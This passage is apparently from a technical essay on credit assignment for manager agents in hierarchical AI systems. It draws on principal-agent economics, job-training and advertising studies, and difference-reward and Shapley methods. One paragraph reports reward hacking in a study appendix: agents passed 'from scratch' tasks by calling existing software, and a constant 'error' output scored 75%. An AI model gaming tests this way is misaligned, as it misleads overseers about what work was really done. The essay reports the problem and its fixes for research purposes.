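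An organisation writes far more text than one agent, so Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had produced as many tokens. On the 11 benchmarks in this comparison where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, the extra tokens alone recovered about four fifths of the total gain. The organisation had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the time.

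They also ran eight agents separately on each task and had the same model pick the best answer. This setup is the closest to an unguided worker, because the agents had no manager and could not talk to each other. The organisation scored less than a point higher on average, but the gap varied widely.

| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation | One agent, same number of tokens | Eight separate agents |
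|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

Coordination seems to help when a job has parts that somebody must put together, as in JobBench, and to hurt when one lucky attempt is enough and the right answer is easy to recognise. But the comparison removes the CEO, the hiring, the shared files and the message board all at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

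The mix of roles also changed during training. In software-building environments, lead engineers made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 training steps and 11% by the end. The leads mostly built things themselves, so their growing share doesn't show that middle management became useful. They made twice as many production tool calls as other specialists and spent only 6.5% of their calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Other agents constantly consulted the leads' work and built on it.

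Zarov and colleagues say they don't estimate any agent's contribution, and they describe the causal effects of the new roles as unresolved. If two organisations scored the same, their CEOs would get the same credit, even if one wrote excellent role descriptions and the other's specialists ignored the descriptions they were given. Replacing the CEO's assignments with generic ones, while keeping the specialists and tools fixed, could distinguish these cases.

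An appendix on reward hacking has a section about "delegation", which there means a program passing its tests by handing the job to existing software, rather than a manager assigning work. This happened in some environments that required the organisation to write a program from scratch. A server that was supposed to be written in Rust started a Python server instead, and a C compiler ran gcc, a standard compiler already on the machine. This resembles the StarCraft units that left the fighting to the game's built-in AI. The researchers responded by checking the source code and the build before the program ran, and kept runtime restrictions only as a backup.

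Another problem in the same appendix is closer to a manager that always names A. In one environment, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result. Most fixes for such problems change the scoring so that a constant answer earns about zero.

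## What principal-agent theory explains and where the comparison fails

Economists studied misplaced credit long before anyone trained a hierarchy of neural networks. In a principal-agent relationship, a principal pays an agent to act for it, as a client pays a lawyer or a board pays a chief executive. The principal sees the result but not everything the agent did to produce it, which economists call hidden action. This creates moral hazard, meaning that an agent who finds effort burdensome will make less of it if pay doesn't depend on it.

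Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), sets out the basic model. The agent chooses an effort $e$, which has a private cost, and produces output $x = e + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is luck or measurement error. The principal offers a contract $s(x)$ that pays according to output, and keeps the remainder. Since output depends partly on luck, this pay is risky, and most people want compensation for bearing risk. The best contract balances the stronger incentive from tying pay to output against the cost of that compensation.

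### The manager in the middle

A manager in a hierarchical agent has two principal-agent relationships. It is the worker's principal, because it names the targets the worker is meant to reach. It is also the designer's agent, because the designer wants the rubble cleared and rewards the manager by some measure of how well that goes. When a manager always names the nearest square, the failure is in the second relationship, because the designer rewards the manager for results it didn't cause.

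Shu and Tian (2018), in *M3RL*, studied the first relationship. They trained a manager to offer contracts to self-interested workers, whose differing skills and preferences it had to infer from their behaviour. A contract names a goal and a bonus for reaching it. The worker pursues whichever goal is worth most to it, counting the bonus. In one environment, where four workers at a time dig up resources, the trained manager did about as well as one that was given every worker's true skills and preferences.

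The manager's own reward in that environment credits it for work its workers would have done anyway. It gets 3 for each resource that a worker collects under contract, minus the bonus of 1 or 2 it pays the worker. A worker values its favourite resource at 1 and the others at 0. If the manager contracts the worker to collect its favourite, the smaller bonus is enough and the manager nets 2. To be sure the worker will switch to a different resource, the manager must pay 2, and it nets 1. So, other things being equal, the manager does better by paying workers for what they already wanted to do. Resources collected without a contract earn the manager nothing, so a team with no manager scores zero under this formula no matter how much it collects.

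Shu and Tian's other environment mostly avoids this. Workers gather materials and craft them into items, and the manager earns 10 for each finished top-level item and nothing for materials. Everything goes into a common inventory, so a contract for material that a worker would have gathered anyway is only an expense. But both experiments were meant to test how a manager can get useful work out of workers with other preferences. They did not address the other half of the problem, which is whether the designer rewards the manager for the right thing.

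Hidden action doesn't describe that half well either. Holmström's principal can't see the agent's effort but knows how likely each output is at each level of effort. The designer of a hierarchy has nearly the opposite problem, because they can see every target the manager named in a log but don't know what would have happened under a different one. Orchestrators built from language models are somewhere in between, since anyone can read their briefs, but reading a hundred of them is a poor way to find out which ones affected the outcome.

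### Splitting a reward and copying it

The economic model that looks most like a shared reward is the team problem in Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Several people produce something together, and nobody can observe anyone else's effort, only their combined output.

Take two partners with efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$. Their output is $e_1 + e_2$, and effort costs each of them $e_i^2/2$. The efficient efforts maximise output minus both costs:

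$$e_1 + e_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}e_1^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}e_2^2 .$$

An extra unit of effort adds 1 to output and $e_i$ to cost, so each partner should choose $e_i = 1$. If they split the output equally, however, the first partner maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}e_1^2 ,$$

and stops at $e_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}$, because half of anything extra goes to the other partner. The second does the same. Their joint surplus is 0.75, when it could have been 1.

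Holmström proved that no rule that divides exactly the total output among the partners can make efficient effort an equilibrium, and Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) give the full proof. Suppose both partners are at the efficient effort and one cuts back from 1 to 0.99. That saves the partner about 0.01 in effort and lowers output by 0.01. To deter this, the rule must lower the shirker's pay by about 0.01. But nobody knows which partner shirked, so the rule has to lower both partners' pay by that much, or about 0.02 altogether. Output has fallen by only 0.01, so the rule would leave about 0.01 of the output undivided.

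The solution is to let some money leave the team. Suppose each partner gets 0.8 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one partner chooses an effort of 1, the other gains by doing the same, since 0.8 is more than the 0.5 it costs. Both partners doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither would gain by reaching 2 alone. When output reaches 2, the remaining 0.4 goes to an outsider. Holmström thus finds a new role for a principal, which is to run a scheme that doesn't balance the budget. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that such schemes don't generally achieve efficient effort when the partners dislike risk.

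Under a shared reward each level receives the whole result, so the idle manager is not a free rider in this sense. If the partners were rewarded this way, the first would maximise $e_1 + e_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}e_1^2$ and choose an effort of 1. A firm would then have to pay its two partners a total of 4 for an output of 2, but a training algorithm can give the same reward to any number of networks because the reward is only a number.

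A manager network also usually has no effort to save, because it uses the same computation to name C as to name A. On the three-position grid, halving the manager's share of the reward would turn 1.9 and 2.1 into 0.95 and 1.05, which leaves C ahead. One exception is ReMA's training formula, whose bias towards short conversations had much the same effect as a penalty for writing. A designer can also penalize the use of tokens or time.

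Risk drops out as well. In the simplest version of Holmström's model, the agent's best share of the output is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''},$$

where $r$ is the agent's aversion to risk, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the output and $c''$ is how steeply the marginal cost of effort rises. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, so $r$ is zero and the best share is 1. The theory therefore recommends paying the manager the full result, which is what a shared reward does. Noise still does harm, but it does so by slowing down learning, whereas in the economic model it makes the contract expensive.

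So the best-known result about teams explains little here. Two other parts of the theory are more useful, one about what a principal can infer from a result and the other about pay based on a proxy.

### What a cleared target reveals

Under Holmström's informativeness principle, if the principal already sees output $x$, making a contract depend on another signal $y$ is valuable if and only if $y$ adds information about what the agent did. His example is insurance against burglary. If precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not the amount stolen, the size of the loss adds no information about the customer's care, so the customer should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest.

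A target bonus makes the manager's reward depend on the team's total and on whether the worker cleared the target. Suppose that the designer can't see which position the manager named, that the worker's successes on the three-position grid are independent, and that the team has cleared two blocks.

| Result | Probability if the manager named A | Probability if it named C |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, including the target | 0.738 | 0.160 |
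| Two blocks, but not the target | 0.009 | 0.320 |

The evidence favours the worse choice by nearly five to one when the worker clears the target, and the better choice by about 36 to one when it misses. The bonus therefore rewards the outcome that points to the worse choice. In Holmström's model, the best contract pays more when the evidence favours the action the principal wants, which here would mean rewarding the manager when the worker misses. That would be a bad design, because a manager could then earn the bonus by naming squares that no worker can reach. Still, the result shows that a high rate of cleared targets tells us little about whether the manager chose well.

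In practice the designer can see in the log that the manager named A, so the worker's success adds nothing to what the designer knows about the manager's choice. The designer lacks information about $\varepsilon$, which here includes everything the worker would have cleared without help. Holmström notes that a signal the agent can't control can still be valuable for what it reveals about luck. This is the reason for relative performance evaluation, which compares an agent with others who faced the same conditions. An unguided worker on the same map provides such a comparison. Difference rewards, which subtract what the system would have earned under a default choice, are the technical counterpart.

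The same argument comes up over executive pay. Holmström cites Bebchuk and Fried, who object to chief executives profiting from a strong economy and want to filter out the luck by comparing firms. Holmström agrees in many cases but not all. For example, oil executives ought to respond to the oil price when they invest, so removing it entirely from their pay would distort their decisions. He also warns that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation or lead to collusion. A learned system can exploit a comparison too, as PAIRED's task-setter did. In his 1982 paper, Holmström concluded that competition among agents is valuable only as a way of extracting information. By that reasoning, an unguided worker is useful for measuring how easy the map was, and making it the manager's rival adds nothing.

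### Pay for the wrong task

The second useful result comes from Holmström and Milgrom's work on agents with several tasks. In a variant that Holmström credits to Baker, the principal values only the first of two activities, $B = e_1$, but can measure only their sum, $x = e_1 + e_2$. Holmström calls the second activity manipulation.

Suppose each activity again costs $e_i^2/2$, and the agent receives a commission $\alpha$ on the measure. The agent chooses $e_1 = e_2 = \alpha$. The principal gains $\alpha$, the two efforts together cost $\alpha^2$, and the surplus $\alpha - \alpha^2$ is largest at $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$. At a full commission of 1, the cost of manipulation cancels the net gain from productive effort, so the surplus is zero. The principal therefore does best with a weak incentive, even though the measure contains no noise.

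Wells Fargo is Holmström's main example. The bank pushed its branch managers hard to sell more products to existing customers, and measured their performance daily. Eventually some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts raised measured performance and earned bonuses, but brought in only about $2.6 million in profits, while the penalties came to $185 million.

Under a target bonus, naming a position that the worker is about to clear corresponds to $e_2$. The conclusion also carries over, because the manager on the three-position grid prefers A only when the bonus is large. The comparison with Wells Fargo is loose, because the accounts were shams while the rubble at A actually disappears.

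The two activities also compete more directly on the grid than in this example, because a manager that names A can't name C in the same episode. Holmström considers the corresponding case for people, in which an agent divides a fixed amount of time between a task that is easy to measure and one that is essential but impossible to measure. The principal then does best to offer no incentive for either task. The agent will still do some work if a little of it is pleasant, and will divide the time as the principal wishes. This is a reason to drop the target bonus altogether, and it is a stronger reason for a manager network than for a person, because the network needs no inducement to work.

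But designers rarely add a target bonus to make a manager work harder. Kreidieh and colleagues, for instance, added one to help the manager learn which targets its worker could reach. The economic model leaves out this kind of learning because its agents already know what their actions lead to. The designer of the rubble grid can also count the blocks and reward the manager for the total, whereas Holmström's principal pays for $x$ because $B$ is impossible to measure.

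Firms often respond to measurement problems with rules instead of incentive pay. Most employees have fixed wages, and their employers restrict what else they can do during working hours. Holmström argues that such restrictions matter more when incentives are weak. A designer could similarly forbid the manager to name any position that the unguided worker clears more than, say, 80% of the time. On the original grid, this would leave only C. But in the version where detours to C seldom succeed, the rule would force the manager to make things worse unless the manager could also choose to name nothing.

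### Monitoring the monitor

If workers need a manager to watch them, somebody may have to watch the manager. *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) gives the classic answer that the person who measures the others' contributions should be the residual claimant, keeping whatever is left after everyone else is paid. The right to this remainder, essentially the firm's profit, gives the monitor a reason to do the job well (Fraser Institute, 2023).

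A manager with a shared reward already has most of this incentive. If the worker receives a fixed reward of 1 per episode and the manager keeps the remainder, the manager gets 0.9 after naming target A and 1.1 after naming target C, so it still does better by naming C. When the worker ignores its targets, the remainder is 0.9 whatever the manager names. Keeping the remainder gives the manager a reason to look for a better target but no information about where to find one, and the remainder still includes everything the worker would have produced unaided.

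Owners who supervise people who don't need it lose time they could have spent on something else, but manager networks usually face no such loss. A designer could imitate it by letting the manager name no target and giving it a small penalty for each target it does name. With a penalty of 0.05, naming nothing on the original grid earns 1.9, naming A earns 1.85 and naming C earns 2.05. If the worker ignores its targets, every target earns 1.85, so training would favour naming nothing, and anyone reading the log could see that the manager was contributing nothing. A penalty above 0.2 would also lead a helpful manager to name nothing.

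### Training centres paid for their participants' jobs

Public programmes provide the best evidence of what happens when pay depends on outcomes rather than impact. Under the US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, more than 600 local centres offered people on low incomes classroom courses, subsidised work and help with job hunting. Each state compared its centres' results with set standards, mainly for how many participants had jobs when they left or 13 weeks later, and how much those with jobs earned. A successful centre could receive as much as 20 to 30% on top of its regular budget. This money paid for future training and could not go to staff as bonuses.

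A centre could improve these figures by enrolling people who would have found work anyway, a practice known as cream skimming. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, write $Y^1$ for a person's earnings with training and $Y^0$ for the same person's earnings without it. The programme's impact is

$$\Delta = Y^1 - Y^0 ,$$

which has the same form as uplift on the rubble grid. The standards rewarded centres for $Y^1$, and earlier work by Heckman and others suggests that most of the variation in $Y^1$ comes from $Y^0$.

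Nobody can observe both figures for one person, but an experiment can compare groups. At 16 centres, the National JTPA Study randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could enter the programme or to a control group barred from it for 18 months. Heckman and colleagues sorted the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and employment status, and estimated the programme's impact on each. They then tested whether the subgroups that scored well on the performance measures had also gained the most.

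On the whole, the performance measures did not reliably predict the programme's impact. Each extra dollar of hourly wage on leaving the programme was associated with $578 less impact on earnings over the next 18 months among women and $465 more among men, but neither figure was statistically significant. Of the 32 relationships estimated, 20 were negative. Only one was significant at the usual 5% level. It was also negative, and with so many tests it could be due to chance. Men's employment 13 weeks after leaving performed best, with a positive relationship to all four measures of impact, though none of these relationships was clearly different from zero.

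No performance measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in impact between groups. This must be partly because the impact estimates are noisy for small groups, especially over 30 months, where the sample was less than a quarter of the size. But five earlier studies of similar programmes also found mostly weak, mixed or perverse relationships. Such relationships are to be expected, because training leads some people to go on to further education, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

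The damage from cream skimming seems to have been small. Heckman and colleagues compared the earnings distributions of the two groups, assuming that training didn't change how people ranked against one another. Women in the bottom fifth earned nothing over the 18 months with or without the programme. From there up to the top tenth, the gain was positive and roughly constant, so choosing the more employable applicants made little difference to the total gain. Cream skimming does more harm in the rubble grid, where uplift is 0 at A and 0.4 at C. The harm from rewarding easy cases depends on whether the harder ones have more to gain.

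It is also unclear how far staff selected people to improve their figures. At four centres, accepted applicants were less likely to enrol if they were black, poor, less educated or without recent work. This is consistent with cream skimming, but some may have chosen not to enrol. Caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, favoured applicants with low expected earnings even though the standards rewarded the opposite, apparently because they wanted to help those most in need, but this evidence comes from only one centre. In a later review, Barnow and Smith conclude that the standards did little to increase the programme's impact and did lead to attempts to game them. A manager network has only the preferences its training gives it, so it may lack the sympathies that led these caseworkers to act against the reward.

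The officials paid by outcome partly because an experiment takes years, while a centre needs feedback this year, and because randomly refusing people training is politically awkward. Heckman and colleagues add that measuring impact can cost more than the improvement is worth. These obstacles are much smaller for a simulated robot or a gridworld, where a designer can rerun the same episode without the manager's guidance, though the extra runs can be expensive for a team of language models.

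### Advertising to people who were coming anyway

Online advertising is closer to the rubble grid, because the cause of the misplaced credit is clear. If 1,000 people search for "eBay", click the advert at the top of the page, and 200 of them buy something, the campaign report credits the advert with 200 sales. If eBay stopped paying for the advert, the same people might click the free link just below it and make the same 200 purchases.

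Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, measured the returns from paid search in a series of large field experiments at eBay. They found no measurable short-term benefit from adverts tied to searches for the brand's name. For paid search in general, the returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had estimated. Those methods overestimated the returns because people who click on search adverts often already intend to buy.

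Adverts on other search terms did influence new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on frequent customers, whose purchases the adverts didn't change, and the average return was negative. On the grid, the frequent customers correspond to A and the new ones to C. This could happen without anyone at eBay seeking out loyal customers, because the people most likely to search and click were often already planning to buy.

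## Paying the manager only for the difference it makes

eBay learned what its adverts were worth by comparing sales with and without them. A designer can build the same comparison into training, by rewarding the manager for the team's result minus the result under some default choice. This is the difference reward:

$$D = R(\text{actual choice}) - R(\text{default choice}).$$

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) credits the idea to Wolpert and Tumer (2002). On the three-position grid, the obvious default is for the manager to name no target, in which case the worker earns 1.9. The manager then earns $1.9 - 1.9 = 0$ for naming A or B and $2.1 - 1.9 = 0.2$ for naming C.

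The default term doesn't depend on what the manager chose, so any change of target that raises $D$ raises $R$ by the same amount. Neither a target bonus nor an uplift bonus guarantees this. In the version of the grid where detours to C seldom succeed, naming C has an uplift of 0.1 but lowers the shared reward by 0.1. A manager that received the shared reward plus an uplift bonus weighted at more than 1 would get a higher total by naming C. The difference reward for C is −0.1, because it also counts the losses at A and B.

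### What stays fixed when the target changes

For a team of agents, Foerster and colleagues write the difference reward as

$$D^a = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, c^a)),$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of everyone's actions in state $s$, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ is the same list without agent $a$, and $c^a$ is agent $a$'s default action. The other agents' actions stay as they were. That suits units that all act at the same moment, but a manager affects the grid only through its worker. If the worker makes exactly the same moves under the default, it clears the same blocks, and $D$ is zero for C as well as for A.

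*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) describes a version at the opposite extreme, the "wonderful life utility", which compares the actual outcome with one where everything the agent affects is set to zero, roughly as if the agent had never existed. A manager affects any worker that responds to the manager's targets, so the comparison would be with a grid where nobody clears anything, and the manager would get the full 1.9 for naming A.

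In a hierarchy, the comparison should hold fixed the worker's policy and everything before the manager's choice, then let the worker respond. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this for teams of language models in *The Trace Is the State*. They replace one message in a recorded run and rerun everything after it. The comparison is unbiased if the record contains everything the later agents can read, or if any random parts are drawn afresh. It may be biased if the team has changed something outside the record, such as a live website.

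### Comparing with the manager's usual choice

Instead of picking a default, a designer can compare the manager's choice with its own average. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls this the aristocrat utility. In the notation of Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, slightly simplified, it is

$$\Delta R(a) = R(a) - \sum_b \pi(b)\,R(b),$$

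where $\pi(b)$ is the probability that the agent chooses $b$. A manager that names A and C equally often averages 2.0, so it gets −0.1 for A and +0.1 for C.

Foerster and colleagues built the same comparison into COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which estimates the results instead of rerunning episodes. During training, a critic network $Q$ predicts the return from the whole team's actions. The advantage of agent $a$ is

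$$A^a(s,\mathbf{u}) = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},u')),$$

where $\tau^a$ is what that agent has seen and done so far. One pass through the critic gives values for all of the agent's possible actions, so the sum is cheap. In small StarCraft battles where each unit could see only its surroundings, COMA did better on average than the other actor-critic methods they tried. The credit is only as good as the critic, though. Castellini and colleagues point out that the critic learns from its own changing estimates, which makes it hard to train, and they prefer to apply the difference to the reward function itself or to a learned model of it.

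COMA adds little when there is only one manager. If the worker counts as part of the environment, the average in the formula is the return the manager can expect from that state, and most policy-gradient methods already subtract a prediction of that return. COMA is more useful when several managers or workers act at once and each one's exploration adds noise to the others' rewards.

Castellini and colleagues also proved that subtracting the average leaves the expected update unchanged. The two-target manager from earlier shows why. Its logit for C moves in proportion to $1-p$ after it names C and to $-p$ after it names A, where $p$ is the probability of naming C. Subtracting a constant $k$ from every reward changes the average update by

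$$-k\,[\,p(1-p) - (1-p)p\,] = 0.$$

So difference rewards don't make a manager that is stuck on A try C more often.

They do reduce noise. For a manager that names A and C equally often, the gradient from a single episode has these variances on the grid:

| What the manager's reward subtracts | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain shared reward) | 1.11 |
| The result of a separate run with no target | 0.18 |
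| The known unguided average, 1.9 | 0.11 |
| The result of a run with no target and the same luck | 0.06 |

A separate run adds its own random variation, so it works less well than a good estimate of the average. A simulator can avoid this by using the same random numbers in both runs. If the worker ignores its targets, the two runs are then identical and $D$ is always exactly zero. An indifferent manager would no longer come to favour one target by chance.

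### How the default changes the answer

In the grid, the same choice earns a different credit under each default. The third row includes the distant position D, where the team earns only 1.0.

| Default | Team reward under the default | Credit for A | Credit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 1.90 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Random target from A, B and C | 1.97 | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| Random target from A, B, C and D | 1.73 | +0.18 | +0.38 |
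| Average of a manager that names A 90% of the time and C 10% | 1.92 | −0.02 | +0.18 |
| Average of a manager that always names C | 2.10 | −0.20 | 0 |

C stays 0.2 ahead of A in every row, so each default trains the manager in the same direction. The defaults differ in what a score of zero means. If the default is a random target and D is among the options, a manager that always names A appears to help, but it only avoids a mistake that the unguided worker wouldn't have made. If the default is the manager's own average, even the best possible manager scores zero. The aristocrat utility can therefore help to train a manager, but it can't show whether the manager is worth having.

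*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows the same effect with a single agent that has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. When the agent is compared with one that acts at random, nearly every step gets similar credit, since they all had to be right. Picking up the key and opening the door keep their credit when the comparison is with an agent that takes the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls, but the steps after the door get almost none, because that agent would have taken them too.

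For a language-model orchestrator, the equivalent of the unguided worker is a subagent that gets the user's question word for word.

### Shapley values

Removing one agent at a time can miss the value of agents that duplicate each other. Suppose a team has two fact-checkers, either of whom alone would raise its success rate from 60% to 80%. Removing one changes nothing, so each has a difference reward of zero, although removing both would lower the rate by 20 points.

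Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, solve this by considering every possible group. If $v(Z)$ is the result that a group $Z$ achieves, agent $i$'s share in a team $N$ of $n$ agents is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{Z \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|Z|!\,(n-|Z|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(Z \cup \{i\}) - v(Z)\big].$$

An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the members join one by one in a random order. Each fact-checker gets 10 points. On the grid, the manager alone earns nothing and the worker alone earns 1.9. When the manager names C, the pair earns 2.1, so the manager's share is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) = 0.1$ and the worker's is 2.0. When the manager names A, the manager's share is 0 and the worker's is 1.9.

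The default still matters, because if a subagent achieves nothing without a brief, an orchestrator that only passes on the question gets half the credit for the answer.

The number of groups doubles with each new agent. An organisation with a CEO and eight specialists has 512 groups, and each needs at least one run. Li, Lee and Bareinboim treat every action in an episode as a separate player, so 100 actions form $2^{100}$ groups. They sample groups at random and use each sampled rerun to update the estimates for all actions at once. One rerun per episode doubles the amount of simulation.

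They tested their method on a 100-step task in which the first action leads to one of two branches. In one branch the last action decides the reward, and in the other a coin flip does. With a noise-free reward, several simpler methods did as well or better. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3, their method beat all the others. In another test it needed fewer episodes, but each episode required 16 reruns, so it saved no simulation overall.

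### Credit for results that come later

A manager may name dozens of targets in one episode, and a block may not fall until long after the choice that mattered. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), measure each action's contribution to each later reward separately. For an outcome $u$ that can happen once, their coefficient is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(u \mid s, a)}{P(u \mid s)} - 1,$$

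which is positive if action $a$ makes the outcome more likely than the agent's usual behaviour does.

For the manager that names A and C equally often, block A falls 85% of the time on average and 90% of the time after the manager names A, so its coefficient is only 0.06. Block C falls 30% of the time on average and 50% of the time after the manager names C, so its coefficient is 0.67. Weighted by how often each block falls, naming C gets −0.05 for A, −0.05 for B and +0.20 for C. The total of +0.10 equals the aristocrat utility, but the separate terms also show the designer how much each block contributes.

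Meulemans and colleagues warn against measuring contributions to whole states instead of rewards, and a hierarchy could easily run into this problem. Suppose the recorded state includes the manager's target. The outcome "A was the target and block A fell" can happen only if the manager named A, so the coefficient rises from 0.06 to 1. The updates are still right on average, but the method loses much of its noise reduction. They proved that it becomes as noisy as basic policy gradient in the extreme case where every sequence of actions leads to a different state. When they measured contributions to rewards instead, the method kept working in their tests as they lengthened the delay between picking up a key and using it, while the other methods got worse.

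### When the worker comes to depend on the manager

All these methods assume that the default result is a fair benchmark, but in a hierarchy, the manager helps train the worker that produces it.

Suppose the worker learns to wait for orders. With no target, it now clears A and B with probability 0.5 each and C with probability 0.1, for a total of 1.1. Naming A raises the chance at A to 0.9, so the team earns 1.5. The manager's difference reward is $1.5 - 1.1 = +0.4$, twice what it used to get for naming C, although the team earns less than the old worker did alone. If the baseline is a frozen copy of the old worker, the manager's reward is $1.5 - 1.9 = -0.4$.

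The two figures answer different questions, and the gap between them is the cost of the worker's dependence:

$$\underbrace{1.5 - 1.9}_{-0.4} \;=\; \underbrace{(1.5 - 1.1)}_{+0.4} \;+\; \underbrace{(1.1 - 1.9)}_{-0.8}.$$

An ordinary policy-gradient update doesn't push the manager to make its worker helpless, because each update treats the current worker as fixed. The worker can still become dependent, since if it always receives a target, it never practices without one. Training several manager–worker pairs and keeping the one with the largest difference reward would select for this dependence. PAIRED's task-setter similarly gained by making its comparison agent do badly.

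Freezing a copy of the worker prevents this, but the designer has to store the copy and run extra episodes with it. A copy from early in training is a weak benchmark, and a good one may require training a separate worker with no manager. The copy also goes out of date. If practice raises the current worker's chances at A and B to 0.95 whether or not it has a target, the team earns 2.0, and a manager that names A gets +0.1 for progress it had nothing to do with. Replacing the copy regularly fixes that, but each replacement also lowers the benchmark by however much the worker has come to depend on orders.

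A frozen benchmark also doesn't help the manager choose better actions. With the dependent worker, naming A is better than naming nothing, whether we subtract 1.9 or 1.1. The −0.4 is mainly useful to the designer, who can respond by training the worker without targets in some episodes.

### Credit for a planner's message

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference reward for a pair of language models. A Thinker writes some reasoning about a maths problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The Thinker's reward is based on the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. If the Solver gets the answer right either way, the Thinker gets zero. The Solver's own reward combines the team result with its solo result, which rewards it for staying good at working alone.

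They compared this with a shared reward on four models and up to five sets of maths problems. The difference reward did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons. On MATH500, it gained 1.0 to 2.2 points for every model, or 5 to 11 problems out of 500. Each figure comes from a single run, and the method used extra computation for the solo answers. Removing the Thinker after training lowered the MATH500 score by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models they tested, so the Solver was making some use of the Thinker's messages.

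The small gains aren't surprising. GRPO already subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score, so subtracting the same solo score from every rollout would have no effect. If each rollout has its own solo run, random variation in those runs adds noise.

Chen, Sun and colleagues object to using a deleted message as the default for comparison, because the next agent then reads a prompt that it would never normally see. This shifts the credit for every possible message at that point by the same amount, so the messages keep their ranking but comparisons between agents are no longer valid. Their method, C3, instead draws several alternative messages from the same model, runs the task to the end with each one, and compares each result with the average of the others.

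The experiments used a Reasoner that writes a plan and an Actor that carries it out, which is close to a manager and a worker. For each problem, C3 tried two plans and had the Actor write four solutions to each. That takes 10 messages, while eight independent runs take 16. Over five training runs, C3 averaged 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a method that gave both agents one score for the whole run and 69.3% for one with a learned critic. The advantage was smaller when longer answers were allowed. Across four benchmarks, C3 gained 2.3 points over the starting model and the critic-based method gained 1.2. Each of these two results comes from a single trained model.

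They also compared credit estimates from four continuations per message with more thorough estimates from 16. The rank correlation was 0.69, versus 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. But for the first agent in a chain of ten, rankings of its messages from two halves of the same data showed almost no agreement (0.01), mainly because its choice of message hardly affected the result. The credit for a manager that makes no difference would also be mostly noise. Zhang adds that this kind of credit takes more computation as the run gets longer and the number of messages grows.

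C3 compares a plan with other plans from the same Reasoner, so it has the same limitation as the aristocrat utility. When all the plans perform equally well, they all get zero, whether they are useless or excellent.

### Changing one line of an orchestrator's plan

*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies counterfactual credit to an orchestrator that designs a whole team. For each question, the orchestrator writes a structured plan that lists the agents and specifies each one's duty, its model size, and whose output it should read. Training uses GRPO on the result of the whole plan and also tests one detail. The algorithm makes one of three edits: it removes a link between two agents, replaces a specific duty with a generic one, or switches an agent to a smaller model. It then runs the edited plan and compares the rewards. If the original plan did better, training makes the orchestrator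 more likely to write the original detail; otherwise, it makes the edited detail more likely. This credit applies only to the words in the edited field.

Replacing a subagent's specific duty with a generic one is a good test of a brief, because the subagent still has a job to do. The algorithm ignores reward differences below 0.01, so a specific duty that makes no difference gets no credit.

| | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school maths) | AQuA (algebra) |
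|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with GRPO alone | 83.08% | 93.40% | 85.43% |
| Accuracy with counterfactual credit added | 84.32% | 94.32% | 86.22% |
| Change in tokens used by subagents | −15.5% | −10.2% | −31.7% |
| Accuracy with generic duties throughout | 82.43% | 92.72% | 83.07% |

The accuracy gains from counterfactual credit are small, at two questions out of 254 on AQuA. The token savings are more convincing, and they fit the reward, which favours correct answers and plans that use few tokens. Training, however, used 21.6% more tokens because the edited plans had to run too, even though the system reused any subagent output that the edit didn't affect.

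The last row suggests that the specific briefs added between 1.6 and 3.2 points, so most of the system's accuracy didn't depend on them. The method also needed careful tuning, because doubling the weight on the counterfactual credit lowered accuracy to 78.4%, 87.3% and 77.6%, well below GRPO alone.

Editing one agent's duty at a time has the same weakness as removing one fact-checker. If two agents do the same work, making either one's duty generic may not change the result. Crediting each agent separately also takes extra work that isn't always necessary, since Avalon-M1 learned to work as an organisation without it.

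### Passing the manager's advantage down

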